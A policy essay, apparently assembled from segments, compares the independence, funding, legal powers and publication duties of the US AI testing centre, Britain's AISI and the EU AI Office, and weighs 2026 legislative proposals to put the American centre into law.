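A country could probably meet the Act's requirement that staff be "permanently available" with evaluators on two-year contracts, as long as it always had a trained successor ready. The requirement sensibly concerns the ability to do the work rather than the type of contract. But the Act sets no minimum number of staff, and if a country falls short, the Commission's main remedy is to bring a case against it at the EU's Court of Justice, which can take years.

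Many EU countries missed the AI Act's August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. The Commission gave these delays as one reason when it proposed that November to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. It is unclear how many experts the authorities have now. The Commission has to pass the countries' reports to the European AI Board, a committee of member states, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them.

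Experience with data protection suggests that the duty in Article 70 of the AI Act won't be enough by itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required countries since 2018 to give their data protection authorities the resources they need, but in 2021 most of those authorities told the European Data Protection Board that they had too few staff. Article 70 also doesn't cover the AI Office, so no equivalent rule protects the staff who evaluate the most capable models.

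### The halt in publication and the White House

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer. In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to another newspaper, which cited several people familiar with the matter. Congress began asking about the halt in August. The nonprofit Protect Democracy also sued federal agencies over how little they disclose about their testing of leading models (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

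Despite the halt, the centre published assessments in July of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the instruction may have applied mainly to American models.

The centre's own files may be as good as ever, and a new team could still use them. But without published reports, outsiders can't help find mistakes in the files.

In November ABC News reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could have the centre's findings altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

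The export decision supports the more hopeful reading, because the centre had expertise but hardly anyone used it. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart, according to Transformer. OpenAI and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from the American centre, although the centre may have found some that the companies left out.

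So far, though, there is more evidence of political control. The centre has lost most of its public reports and a director the White House didn't want, and the new arrangement has brought no extra money. The arrangement's informality is also a problem, because if an official asks for a softer conclusion over the phone, the centre's next team may never learn that the original was different. Evaluators can guard against this by storing a dated copy of each report before it leaves the office and logging every later change and who requested it.

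AISI is also part of a ministry, and it still passes on bad news. On November 29, 2026, its two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they stressed that they were highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof those methods will work for more powerful systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published it that afternoon.

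This is a good sign, but not a hard test of AISI's independence, because Burnham had already promised to put AI at the top of his G20 agenda and the warning helped his case. AISI has no legal right to publish a letter that a prime minister would rather keep private. Its security may depend mostly on support from both main parties. Burnham, who is Labour, credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute.

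| | US centre | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | £66 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Planning period | One year | Several years for the ministry, but not guaranteed for AISI | Seven-year ceilings with annual budgets |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary | Voluntary | The Commission can demand it under Article 92 |
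| Penalties for developers | None of its own | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Basis in law | None of its own; bills pending | None of its own | The AI Act, which gives the powers to the Commission |
| Who can overrule it | The Commerce Department and, in practice, the White House | Ministers | The Commission's political leadership |
| Publication of results | Reports on leading models halted in June 2026 | Regular, but at the government's discretion | No general duty to publish evaluations |

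The EU has the strongest powers, but its AI Office isn't politically independent either. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias, while the AI Office is an ordinary part of the Commission. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, which has objected to the EU's fines on American technology companies, so it might hesitate to make a finding against an American developer.

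### Putting the American centre into law

An administration can rename, shrink or close the American centre without asking Congress. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would change that by establishing the centre in law as part of NIST. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access might have allowed the centre's evaluators to be heard before the decision on Mythos. The Commerce Department would also have to report to Congress every year on gaps in the centre's staff, a duty similar to the one in Article 70.

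Under the June 16 text, the centre still has no power to regulate, and testing remains voluntary. Up to 15 experts could earn as much as the vice president, outside normal federal pay rules. Information from a developer would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and no government in the United States could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. This restriction might encourage developers to be candid but could leave officials unable to act on a dangerous finding.

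The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but later withdrew the amendment. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the cap of 15 experts. According to Transformer, a House rule keeps such bills within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million.

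The centre would also close after five years unless Congress renewed it. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money. Evaluators offered a job there in 2030 would have to guess whether Congress would renew the centre.

The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on June 25, 2026, after adding duties to study AI agents and AI systems that do AI research. The full House does not appear to have voted on it. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A similar bill passed the same committee in September 2024, with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but went no further, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

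A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House on July 23 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It takes its proposals for audits and transparency reports from the draft Great American AI Act. It would also establish the centre in law and have it license auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In August one of its supporters, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

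Even a strong statute can fail to protect an official from dismissal. By law, a president may remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving any such reason. The AI bill would give the centre's director neither that protection nor a fixed term. A statute would still be worth having, because closing the centre would take a public vote and Congress could point to specific duties the administration had neglected.

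### Moving the centre out of NIST

Some lawmakers want to move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department or to another department. The Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that an American product is dangerous. The Department of Energy has experience in national security and supercomputing agreements with AI companies, according to Transformer. The bill allows, but doesn't require, the commerce secretary to study a move within the department.

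The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is a precedent for separating an investigator from a department with other goals. It became independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, partly because it sometimes has to examine that department's decisions. Full independence would do more for the AI centre than a transfer to the Department of Energy, where it would still answer to a cabinet secretary.

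A move would also disrupt the centre's work. Its evaluators would lose easy access to the NIST statisticians who developed methods for comparing benchmark scores, and to colleagues with decades of experience testing on hidden data. They might need new computer systems and clearances, and some would probably leave. The White House asked the evaluators to report to it even though they were part of NIST. It seems better to settle the centre's duties and funding first and consider a move later.

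### Longer funding and fees on developers

Money from outside the annual budget protects an office from Congress, but not from its own leaders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve. In February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. A law for an AI testing office could prevent this by making the payment automatic.

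Developers could also pay for testing. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which used them to hire hundreds of reviewers and decide on new drugs faster. Congress renews the programme every five years, so the agency can plan beyond a single year's budget. Fees don't always let an agency plan further ahead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend.

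Dependence on a few payers is a bigger risk. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US bank regulator, was funded by fees from savings banks, which could switch regulators by changing their charters. Its largest payer, Washington Mutual, provided more than a tenth of its revenue and collapsed in 2008. Congress abolished the regulator after the financial crisis. An AI office that raised its $20 million budget equally from five developers would depend on each for a fifth of its funding.

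Fees would work badly with voluntary testing, because a developer could save money and avoid criticism by no longer cooperating. The law would have to make large developers pay whether or not the office tested their models that year. The EU already has a similar charge for the largest online platforms, which pay the Commission up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for supervision. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no such charge for developers of general-purpose models.

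### A duty to publish

The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow, but not require, the centre's director to publish evaluations. The director would also need a developer's consent before releasing information the developer had supplied. A director under pressure from the White House could publish nothing, which would leave the centre in the same position as after June 2026.

The law requires the National Transportation Safety Board to publish reports on the accidents it investigates. The Board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but this requirement gives it some influence even when officials would prefer to ignore it. An AI office with a similar requirement would need exceptions for hidden test questions, working attacks and developers' secrets. It could still publish which version of a model it tested, what kinds of test it ran, the main results with their margins of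 error, and the reason for anything it left out.

The law also has to specify what triggers a report. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility must publish economic forecasts, but in September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without requesting a forecast, and the public got no official estimate of their effects at the time. Under a 2024 law, the office has to assess major tax and spending plans even if ministers haven't asked. For an AI office, the equivalent trigger would be a model's public release. If the office has tested the model, it would have to publish a summary within, say, 90 days.
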